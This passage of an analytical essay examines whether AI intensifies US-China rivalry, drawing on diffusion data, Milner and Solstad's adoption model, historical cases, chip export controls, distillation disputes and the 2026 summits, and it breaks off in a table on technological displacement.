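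Many Americans were alarmed. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol in 1987, after a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. By the end of the decade, some polls found that more people worried about Japan's economy than about Soviet arms. In 1991 two American writers published *The Coming War with Japan*.

The United States and Japan did not build up their militaries against each other. Japan continued to rely on American nuclear protection and host tens of thousands of American troops, and it spent only about 1 per cent of its output on defence. The dispute counts both for and against the claim. Competition over a general-purpose technology caused tariffs, a blocked takeover and much popular hostility between countries that were not security rivals, but it did not make them security rivals. Washington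 used many of the same economic tools against Japan that it later used against China, but kept its strictest technology restrictions for the Soviet Union, which it considered an enemy.

The alliance may have survived for reasons that had little to do with technology. Japan needed American protection, which gave Washington much influence over it, and both countries feared the Soviet Union. The alliance continued after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but by then Japan's economy had begun to stagnate, and American firms regained the lead in the world chip market in 1993. Nobody knows how the United States would have treated Japan if it had kept catching up.

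### Whether AI is spreading as slowly as electricity

Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from breakthroughs in the early 2010s. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. In the bargaining model, such a slow shift gives a declining state little reason to attack early.

AI is reaching firms faster than electricity did. Electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and just over half in 1919. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the Census Bureau's survey of American businesses, shows the share using AI rising from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. If the share kept rising by the same number of points a year, half of all firms would be using AI in about three more years. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms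 With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 20 and 23 per cent of firms surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months. The October share is higher than that, so firms were not exaggerating their plans.

Large employers are well ahead. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated from the same survey that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 staff use AI. According to Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, 55.9 per cent of the American businesses whose payments pass through the finance company Ramp bought an AI product in September. Ramp's customers are not a representative sample, so the Census figure is a better guide to the whole economy, but it counts firms of every size equally, and large firms matter more to the balance of power.

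Firms have so far used AI only lightly. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Executives who used AI themselves did so for only an hour or two a week. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. This limited use resembles the early decades of electricity, when factories had bought electric motors but had not yet rearranged their floors to suit them.

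Figures for China are harder to compare. An IBM survey in 2022, before ChatGPT, found that 58 per cent of Chinese companies had deployed AI, against 25 per cent of American ones. Ding, using broader measures of software skills and business adoption, judged that China was behind. In August 2025 the Chinese government set a target of 70 per cent for the use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, which reflects ambition more than current use. These sources conflict on which country leads, so they cannot show that diffusion is widening the gap between the two countries.

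Evidence on armed forces is thinner. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a generative AI service, to about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. Electricity took decades to become so widely available. But access does not mean that units have changed how they plan or fight, and in Ding and Dafoe's account that change is the slow part. The Chinese military publishes no comparable figure, so outsiders mostly rely on its procurement notices, which show what it wants to buy.

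AI might also spread faster than earlier technologies. Wei and Solingen ask whether it can drive its own diffusion by replacing workers. People had to rewire factories for electricity, but AI agents can already write and test the software a company needs to use AI. If they took over much of this work, the 2050s would be much too late a date, a shortage of engineers would hold a country back less, and access to computing power would matter more.

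AI could spread quickly to both the United States and China, so faster diffusion would not necessarily be dangerous. Ding and Dafoe's theory gives no strong reason to expect otherwise, because both countries have large AI industries for their armed forces to draw on. The greater danger would come from rapid gains that only one of them could obtain. Horowitz's condition about computing costs describes how that could happen, and is one reason American controls on chip exports to China matter more for the balance of power than a lead in any single AI model.

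## Whether rivalry produces new technology rather than the reverse

American limits on chip exports to China show how rivalry can slow the spread of a technology. A government that fears a rival may also speed up a technology's spread at home. If governments often do this, technology will change fastest when international relations are tense, even if technology does nothing to cause the tension. The claim that transformative technologies intensify great-power rivalry would then have cause and effect the wrong way round.

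### Why a government would override a technology's opponents

Most countries get nearly all their new technology from abroad, so their progress depends on how quickly they adopt it. Milner and Solstad start from this fact in their 2021 article, *Technological Change and the International System*, and add that adoption nearly always has opponents. Firms that have invested in older methods lobby for import bans, monopolies or impossibly strict safety rules. A government that gives in keeps their support but leaves its country weaker than it might have been.

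In Milner and Solstad's model, a government decides how much to support a new technology, with blocking it as the lowest level. Established firms offer political support in return for blocking, and consumers offer it in return for adoption. The country may then get into a dispute with another state. If the two differ greatly in capability, the weaker one backs down. If they are closely matched, both escalate, and the more capable one is more likely to win. Adopting the technology makes a country more capable, and its government, firms and consumers all suffer if it loses.

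A government gains more from adopting a new technology when disputes are common and states are similar in strength. Suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of a dispute, the stronger side always wins, and a government that loses a dispute loses 100 units of support. If states are closely matched, the technology might make the country stronger than a further tenth of its possible opponents. Its chance of losing a dispute would fall by 2 percentage points, which saves the government 2 units of support on average. If states differ more widely, the same technology might move it ahead of only a further twentieth, which saves 1 unit. A government that would lose 1.5 units by defying the established firms would adopt the technology in the first case and block it in the second.

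Greater foreign threats also weaken domestic opposition to new technology. Established firms still dislike it, but a national defeat would hurt them too, so they offer the government less to block the technology.

### The test on two centuries

Milner and Solstad tested the model on data from nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008, covering twenty technologies that included railways, telegrams, electricity, tractors, cars, computers and mobile phones. They measured yearly growth in the number of units of each technology per person, and stopped counting once its use began to fall in the leading country.

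They measured competition by *system concentration*, which is how far a few states hold the world's military and economic capabilities. Each state's share, s, is its average share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. With n states, concentration is

√[(Σs² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Five equal states would score 0. If two of the five held 40 per cent each and the other three split the rest equally, the score would be about 0.41. Low scores mean more competition in the model. Milner and Solstad found that years with low scores had more wars, military disputes and military spending.

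Technologies spread faster when concentration was low. A fall in concentration of one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, raised the expected growth in use from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year. Over ten years, use per person would grow by about 72 per cent instead of 52. This effect was larger than those of democracy, civil war or war between states.

The result held for large and small powers, and inside and outside Europe. It also held when Milner and Solstad removed steel and energy from the concentration index, an important check because steel and electricity are among the twenty technologies. They expected the effect to grow if they dropped televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict, and it grew by about 20 per cent. But the figures in their *Online Appendix* show that it grew by nearly 40 per cent when they dropped transport other than railways, such as ships,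 lorries and aircraft. Armies need all of these, so the pattern across technologies gives little support to the idea that governments were adopting what would help them in a conflict.

The main test also has less evidence than its 82,567 observations suggest, because every country has the same concentration score in a given year, so there are fewer than 200 different scores. These scores move in a few long swings, with peaks after the world wars. Anything else that changed slowly over the same period could produce a similar pattern. For example, allowing for the spread of democracy cuts the estimated effect on the worldwide pace of adoption by about a third.

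The Cold War does not fit well with the idea that rivalry speeds up technology. The appendix to Milner and Solstad's paper reports that technologies spread almost two percentage points a year more slowly during the Cold War than at other times, even after allowing for the concentration of power. Their theory concerns competition among many states of similar strength. A world dominated by two hostile superpowers counts as concentrated, and they suggest that superpowers find it easier to keep technology from others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology. Their results therefore give little reason to expect that a contest between the United States and China would speed up the spread of AI around the world.

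### Timing and the Swedish railways

Milner and Solstad used *Granger tests* to see which change came first. These tests measure whether past values of one series help predict another better than the second series' own past does alone. Changes in concentration over the previous one to four years helped predict how fast technologies would spread, but past adoption did not help predict concentration.

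Prediction is weak evidence of cause, since a falling barometer helps predict a storm without causing it. The test also looks back only four years, so it would miss most of the effect of electricity, which took decades to affect military power. Milner and Solstad themselves think that technology and the distribution of power probably affect each other in the long run.

They add a case study of Swedish railways, in which the order of events is easier to follow. The Swedish parliament rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and private attempts in the 1840s failed. Large landowners feared the political effects of industry, and some opponents warned that railways would spread cholera. Attitudes changed after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, a month before parliament met. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications.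 The government put a naval engineer, Colonel Nils Ericson, in charge of building the main lines and had him plan them with defence in mind. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15 per cent of state revenue.

Swedish politicians already knew that railways could move troops, so a new discovery about the technology does not explain the decision. Historians of Swedish railways also agree that defence was one reason for it. The case provides weaker evidence about concentration, because the Swedes were reacting to a war between Russia and the western powers, and the index had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845. By 1853, Swedish politicians could also see railways making money in Britain and elsewhere.

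### Threats, military money and invention

Milner and Solstad found no sign that lower concentration led to more inventions among their twenty technologies. Their evidence on adoption doesn't explain where new technology comes from, since Sweden could buy a locomotive only after someone had built one. The argument that rivalry produces new technology therefore needs other evidence.

The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor argues in *The Politics of Innovation* (2016) that innovation creates losers who use politics to slow it down, and that governments resist them only when threats from abroad outweigh tensions at home. He calls this condition "creative insecurity". A threatened state needs advanced industries to make its own weapons or to earn the foreign currency to buy them. In his 2018 lecture *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?*, Taylor showed that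 countries involved in more serious military confrontations also had higher rates of innovation between 1975 and 1995. His best examples are Taiwan, Israel and South Korea. He also lists twenty long-lasting democracies that never became leading innovators, which suggests that good institutions are not enough.

The correlation has other possible explanations. Taiwan, Israel and South Korea all had close ties to the United States, and Taylor stresses how much countries learn from foreign training and investment. North Korea has faced severe threats without becoming a leading innovator. Switzerland is among the most innovative countries in his data, although nobody was threatening to invade it. Taylor could reply that Switzerland was insecure because it imports much of its food and energy, but defining insecurity so broadly makes his theory hard to disprove.

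In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, the economist Vernon Ruttan (2006) traced American aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and satellites to military support. The US Army paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer whose first program simulated the ignition of a hydrogen bomb. By 1953 the Army was funding about half of the transistor work at Bell Laboratories, and in 1960 military and related buyers still accounted for almost 80 per cent of semiconductor sales. A Pentagon research agency paid for the network that became the internet and had supported AI research since the early 1960s.

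Ruttan concluded that all six industries would have developed much later without military support. In *Review article*, a response to Ruttan's book, Brauer (2007) objected that Ruttan had traced how the technologies developed without seriously asking how they might have developed otherwise. John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry had a working digital computer in 1941, before the Army-funded ENIAC. Bell Laboratories invented the transistor to improve telephones, and the Army became its most important early customer. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, took over some of the computer-network research in the 1980s, and Brauer asks why it could not have paid for that research from the start. He also thinks that secrecy and military requirements may have made some technologies less suitable for civilians.

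Ruttan's evidence shows convincingly that the Cold War changed the direction of computing and probably sped it up, but not that rivalry is necessary to produce general-purpose technologies. Ruttan notes that private companies first developed electric power, and that foundations and civilian agencies paid for most early research in molecular biology. He also doubted that private firms would fund the next great technology, because the profits would take too long to arrive. Recent AI counts against that forecast. The image-recognition program that drew wide attention to deep learning in 2012 came from a university and ran on chips sold for video games, and private companies have paid for most of the largest systems since.

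### How the two can reinforce each other

Drezner holds that rivalry and technology influence each other. One of his two main examples is nuclear weapons. Two chemists in Berlin discovered in 1938 that they could split uranium atoms, and fear of a German bomb led the United States to turn the discovery into a weapon within seven years. The weapon worsened American relations with the Soviet Union and later helped keep the two countries from fighting. His other main example, the internet, began as a Pentagon network and had its largest effects after civilians took it over.

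Russia's railways towards Germany were part of a similar loop. Russia built them because it feared Germany, and they deepened German fears in turn. A historian could conclude that rivalry drove technology or the reverse, depending on whether they looked only at the decision to build or only at Berlin in 1914. The claim that technology intensifies rivalry can hold even when rivalry prompted the technology, as long as the technology then adds to the hostility.

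### Which came first between the United States and China

Relations between the United States and China were getting worse before either government had a strategy for AI. In 2011 President Obama announced that the United States would shift military and diplomatic attention towards Asia. China began building artificial islands in the South China Sea in 2013, and in May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. The main documents and decisions of the following years show AI entering the dispute gradually:

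| Date | Step | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Washington restricts exports to four Chinese supercomputing institutions, citing nuclear weapons work | None |
| May 2015 | China publishes *Made in China 2025*, a plan to upgrade ten industries | Minor |
| December 2015 | Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary, describes a plan to offset Russian and Chinese military gains | Central |
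| October 2016 | The White House publishes a report on the future of AI | Central, but the report is mostly about research, jobs and safety |
| July 2017 | China publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Central; the plan calls AI a new focus of international competition |
| December 2017 | The US National Security Strategy names China and Russia as challengers to American power | Brief mentions |
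| July 2018 | American tariffs on Chinese goods begin, after an inquiry into technology transfer | Minor |
| October 2019 | Washington restricts exports to several Chinese AI companies | The stated reason is repression in Xinjiang |
| March 2021 | A commission that Congress created urges the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chips | Central |
| September 2022 | Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, calls for "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips | One of several reasons |

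The Pentagon's interest in AI in 2015 fits the view that rivalry comes first. Russia and China had acquired precise long-range missiles of their own, and American officials hoped AI would restore the advantage they had lost. In China, the technology itself had more influence. In March 2016 a program built by DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and many observers think this helped persuade Chinese leaders that they needed a national plan for AI.

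The US National Security Strategy has focused on great-power competition since 2017, according to CIRSD's *The Other Global Power Shift*, a think-tank essay. China's AI plan came out five months before the December 2017 strategy. The plan may have hardened American opinion, but the strategy's main complaints were about trade, stolen trade secrets and China's military build-up. Canada had announced a national AI strategy in March 2017, which did not alarm American officials because Canada was an ally, as Britain was when it tested its atomic bomb.

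The case is weaker if "technology" means more than AI. Hacking, forced technology transfer and industrial plans such as *Made in China 2025* were among the main American grievances from early on. Adopting foreign technology had also helped China grow richer and stronger, and without that growth American officials would have had much less reason to treat it as a rival. By 2021 official American reports described Chinese progress in AI as a threat in its own right, so AI could have deepened the rivalry after that date, though it did not start it.

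## AI in relations between the United States and China

Relations between the United States and China had been getting worse for about a decade by October 2022, when the United States began to restrict exports of the chips used to train large AI models. Since then the two governments have fought over chips, minerals and the copying of AI models. They have also agreed a tariff truce, held three friendly summits in one year and opened talks on the dangers of AI. Only disputes that are about AI, or that AI has made worse, support the claim that AI intensifies rivalry.

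### American limits on chip exports

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exports to China of advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking machines. It also restricted Americans from helping certain Chinese chip factories, according to *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) by the Chinese business magazine Caixin. The department's stated aim was to hold back China's advanced weapons and the speed and accuracy of its military planning, as quoted in *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China’s Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) by the law firm Winston & Strawn.

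Earlier American controls had aimed to keep China a set distance behind. Washington now wanted the largest lead it could get, a change that the think tank CSIS, in *A Seismic Shift*, called fundamental. A later CSIS history, *Where the Chips Fall*, describes three layers of denial. The United States first blocked the chips themselves, then the software and machines for making them, and finally the parts China would need to build such machines. The controls have not tightened steadily since then:

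| Date | American decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Covers slower chips that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the first rule, and Chinese-owned companies abroad | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Adds the high-speed memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | "AI Diffusion Rule", a licensing system for the whole world | Tighter |
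| May 2025 | The new administration declines to enforce that rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Allows sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip it had blocked in April | Looser |
| January 2026 | Considers sales of the more powerful H200 case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Covers chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries | Tighter |

The change of president helps explain why the controls loosened in 2025. Technical progress cannot explain it, because AI improved throughout this period. In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, the company's second-best AI chip according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The US government was to receive a quarter of the revenue. It would have kept the ban if it had cared only about the size of its lead. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises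 License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions that followed in January, including independent testing in the United States and proof that American buyers had enough chips.

The Diffusion Rule is the one case in which fear of AI's spread led Washington to restrict even friendly countries. It would have capped chip sales to many of them, including Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. Those governments and the chip industry protested, and the United States abandoned the rule within months. The controls on China have lasted much longer. Britain and Japan can freely buy the chips barred from sale to China, so American officials evidently worry about who will have the technology as much as about what it can do.

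Chinese companies could not import Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The November 2026 rule restricted this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units on a scale that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H200 chips, while the largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned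 buyers there.

The US rule on remote access to American "super intelligence" technology took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was also leading the talks with China about AI safety.

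Congress wants to go further, and by early December its leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, one of the three would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December, when the bills were not yet law, that criticism from both parties of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, had helped advance the package.

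### China's countermeasures

In May 2023 Chinese regulators barred operators of important infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. That August China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. The clearest retaliation over AI came on 3 December 2024, when China banned exports of both metals to the United States, a day after the United States restricted exports of high-speed memory.

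The larger clash of 2025 began with tariffs. Trump raised American tariffs on Chinese goods above 100 per cent, and China limited exports of rare earths, metals used in the magnets of cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the limits as a response to the tariffs. The limits are therefore evidence of rivalry but only weak evidence about AI. China expanded them in October 2025, soon after Washington had extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, so the later round was partly about technology.

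China has also turned down chips it was allowed to buy. In 2025 its officials discouraged companies from ordering the H20. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent spoke in November 2026 of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while China built its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Chinese commentators, by contrast, argue in Asia Times (2026) that more American restrictions will only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. Either way, loosening the controls no longer restores the trade that existed before 2022, because Beijing now regards dependence on American chips as a danger.

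When the three US chip export-control bills moved forward in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *South China Morning Post*). China's own rare-earth limits have also threatened those supply chains.

### Distillation, military AI and codebreaking

AI has also created a new dispute between the two countries. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The method is *distillation*, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer does not have to steal any code, and may look like an ordinary heavy customer to the stronger model's owner.

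Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. In July talks, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. How much it has helped Chinese companies is uncertain. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) cites an American official who said Washington saw it as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. If the official is right, the chip controls leave Chinese companies a major way to catch up, because distilling a model takes much less computing power than building one from scratch.

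This dispute could not have existed without modern AI. Like the American complaints about Japanese chip sales in the 1980s, it began as a commercial grievance and came to involve national security. But this time American intelligence agencies made the accusation, against companies from a country they already regarded as a military rival.

The American and Chinese armed forces are each adopting AI with the other in mind. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years. Officials said it was meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops, but it fell well short of its target. China's 2019 defence white paper predicted "intelligent warfare", and its military parade in September 2025 featured uncrewed aircraft and submarines. These programmes are the closest thing in the record to an arms race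 over AI, but both countries would probably be modernising their forces anyway because of Taiwan, which China claims and the United States supplies with weapons.

In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted a small team to do any further work with it, according to a summary on the website Digg. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. Their 5 December *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

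The reported request recalls the Cold War, when the same agency persuaded many academic cryptographers to show it their papers before publication. But the agency would worry about a weak cipher whichever government or criminal group might exploit it, so the request is better evidence about official secrecy than about China. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), argued against slowing the research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country.

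### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed a tariff truce in Busan, South Korea, in autumn 2025. It capped American tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20 per cent, and China promised to restore the flow of critical minerals, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). American officials were still complaining about rare-earth supplies the following September.

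Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first American president to do so since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the two leaders wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", but the Washington think tank CSIS thought Beijing was trying to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls (*Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, 2026). The conservative Heritage Foundation judged in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) that "strategic competition remains unchanged".

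AI played a larger part in Xi's visit to Washington in September. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. They also extended the tariff truce by two months and agreed to sign a memorandum on avoiding military crises.

The two governments used different terms for the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports its statement that both sides had accepted the term. The Chinese text, quoted beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout, as does *Urgent* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The difference may be only a matter of taste, but a "superintelligence"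 incident could also mean something much rarer than an AI incident, and neither government had defined the events that would call for a warning. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The third meeting, on 19 November, lasted about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a hug at the airport and no progress on chips. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. This went beyond a November 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement may require little change from the United States, since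 Pentagon policy already requires human judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets in ten seconds would also count as taking part in the decision.

The hostile measures mostly have legal force, and the friendly ones mostly do not:

| Measure | Form | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American chip controls | Government regulations | Binding on companies, which face penalties; Washington can change them at will |
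| The three chip bills | Proposed American law | Not yet in force |
| Tariff truce | A deal between leaders that each government carries out through its own orders | Runs until 10 January 2027; either side can leave |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Separate statements by the two governments | No treaty and no public threshold for a warning |
| Memorandum on military crises | A promise to sign, made in September | Non-binding |
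| Humans in major military decisions | An understanding, as Bessent described it | No treaty and no announced means of checking |

The leaders expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they would have to settle what follows the truce.

Agreements of this kind do not show that the rivalry is mild, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, 26 years before the Cold War ended. Better evidence against intensification is that the United States loosened its chip controls for a year while AI was advancing quickly, and that tariffs fell from their peak. Shared fear of AI also gave the governments a new reason to talk, which fits Root's finding that rivals in his model can cooperate once a danger threatens them both.

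The record supports a limited version of the claim that AI intensifies great-power rivalry. AI has added disputes over chips and distillation to an existing rivalry, and these disputes have outlasted each improvement in relations. But it has not so far made relations worse overall. They were calmer in 2026 than in the spring of 2025, when the two countries quarrelled mostly about trade.

### Whether the two countries are in a race

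American officials usually describe the contest as a race. The Trump administration's action plan of July 2025, *Winning the AI Race*, said that whoever had the largest AI industry would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compared winning this contest to winning the space race. The comparison implies that both countries have the same goal and that reaching it first matters a great deal.

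Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, disputes this in *The Myth of the AI Race*, an essay in Foreign Affairs. He expects neither country to achieve lasting dominance because each leads in different areas: the United States has the best models and the most computing power, while China is strong in manufacturing, robotics and putting AI to practical use. Distillation partly supports his view, since it lets a follower catch up cheaply, but companies can keep their strongest models to themselves so that rivals cannot query them. Kahl also assumes that a small lead will never become permanent, and people who expect AI to speed up its own development think it could. Whether a state would ever consider a preventive attack depends on the same question.

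Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, worries about the effects of describing AI development as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and the philosopher Stephen Cave distinguished three dangers. Talk of a race could discourage caution and cooperation even if nobody was racing. It could help start a real race, in which developers cut corners on safety. Finally, somebody could win the race and misuse the power it gave them. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese government push to build superintelligence, and that American insistence on a race could bring one about.

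Some American statements fit his concern. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that after the September summit Trump was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead. But he agreed to the incident channel at the summit, so thinking in terms of a race did not rule out cooperation. It is also hard to tell whether the word "race" influences policy or only describes policy that officials had already chosen.

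Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to be called an arms race. One estimate he cites put the Pentagon's spending on AI research in 2020 at about $5 billion, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. Most investment in AI is civilian. Scharre still sees a danger that armed forces will rush weapons into service without enough testing, or let combat speed up until people cannot control it.

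His figures are getting old. For the 2026 budget year the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. The two sums do not measure quite the same thing, but if they did, spending would have grown by about 18 per cent a year, fast enough to suggest an arms race. Given that mismatch, and because China publishes no comparable figure, nobody can show that each side's spending responds to the other's.

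Chinese officials usually avoid describing AI as a race when they address foreigners. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on it. China took a similarly friendly line after the September summit, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). At home, Xi told the Communist Party's leaders in April 2025 that China must become self-reliant in AI and concentrate on applying it. This gives Ó hÉigeartaigh some support, because a government racing towards superintelligence would probably put less emphasis on using AI in factories and hospitals.

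Other Chinese statements are more competitive. Before the September summit, state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, citing the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries that July. According to a commentary from Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, competition in advanced technology was still intensifying, but the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. A Chinese company can also be racing even if the government is not. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese business outlet in 2024 that his company was aiming for artificial general intelligence and that its main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

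### How the contest differs from the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union had little trade to lose. In 1979, one of the best years for that trade, they exchanged about $4.5 billion of goods, about 1 per cent of American trade. The United States and China exchanged about $580 billion in 2024, about 11 per cent. Trade on this scale gives companies in both countries a reason to oppose a complete break, and Bessent says the United States wants to "de-risk, not to decouple". It also gives each government ways to hurt the other that Soviet leaders never had. China's rare-earth limits worked because American factories depended on Chinese suppliers.

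Governments owned the nuclear weapons of the Cold War and could decide by themselves to build or limit them, whereas private companies design most AI chips and train most of the leading models. These companies have different interests, and while Nvidia has lobbied to sell chips to China, Anthropic has called for tighter export controls. An incident channel between governments will also depend on companies reporting their own accidents promptly. The contrast with the Cold War is smaller in China, where the Communist Party can direct a private company when it chooses. It is also shrinking in the United States, where the government has been gaining influence over the AI industry through contracts and export licences.

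Limits on missiles were possible partly because each side could count the other's silos by satellite. Limits on AI would be harder to verify, for the reasons that led Vaynman and Volpe to put it in their "dead zone". A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions would be especially hard to verify, because a programmer could remove the human from the process without changing anything an outsider could see. Chips are easier to trace than software. One of the bills in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. This is meant to catch smugglers, but it could one day help to verify an agreement.

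AI also spreads faster than nuclear weapons did. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that reasons through problems step by step, about four months after OpenAI had shown its first such model. Such short gaps make a long monopoly less likely, which weakens one reason for a rival to panic. They also leave little time for diplomacy. The talks that produced the missile agreements of 1972 took two and a half years, and an AI agreement that took that long would cover systems several generations old by the time it was signed.

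The supply of advanced chips is much more concentrated than the supply of uranium turned out to be. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a trust to buy up the known high-grade ore, and the general in charge of the American bomb project thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to catch up. But Soviet geologists found enough uranium in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. China has to buy advanced chips or manufacture them, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's best chips.

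Denial may therefore work for longer than it did with the bomb, which makes it more tempting to Washington and more alarming to Beijing. China has similar leverage through rare earths, since it refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. The Busan truce came only weeks after China expanded its limits on them, so each side's ability to cut the other off may have pushed both towards a deal. That pressure will weaken if each country builds its own supplies.

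Because chip production is concentrated in Taiwan, the possibility of war adds to the economic risk. A war there could stop most production of advanced AI chips, including those that American companies design. AI did not cause the dispute over the island, which dates from 1949, but it has made the chip factories there far more valuable to both the United States and China.

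## Machines, lost livelihoods and political conflict

Rivalry between states is only half of the claim about technology. The other half is about conflict inside a country, and it usually begins with people who lose their living to a machine. The economic explanation has five steps, and any of them can fail:

| Step | What has to happen | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Machines take over paid work | Similar jobs open up elsewhere |
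| Concentrated losses | The losses fall on particular places or trades | Many people each lose a little |
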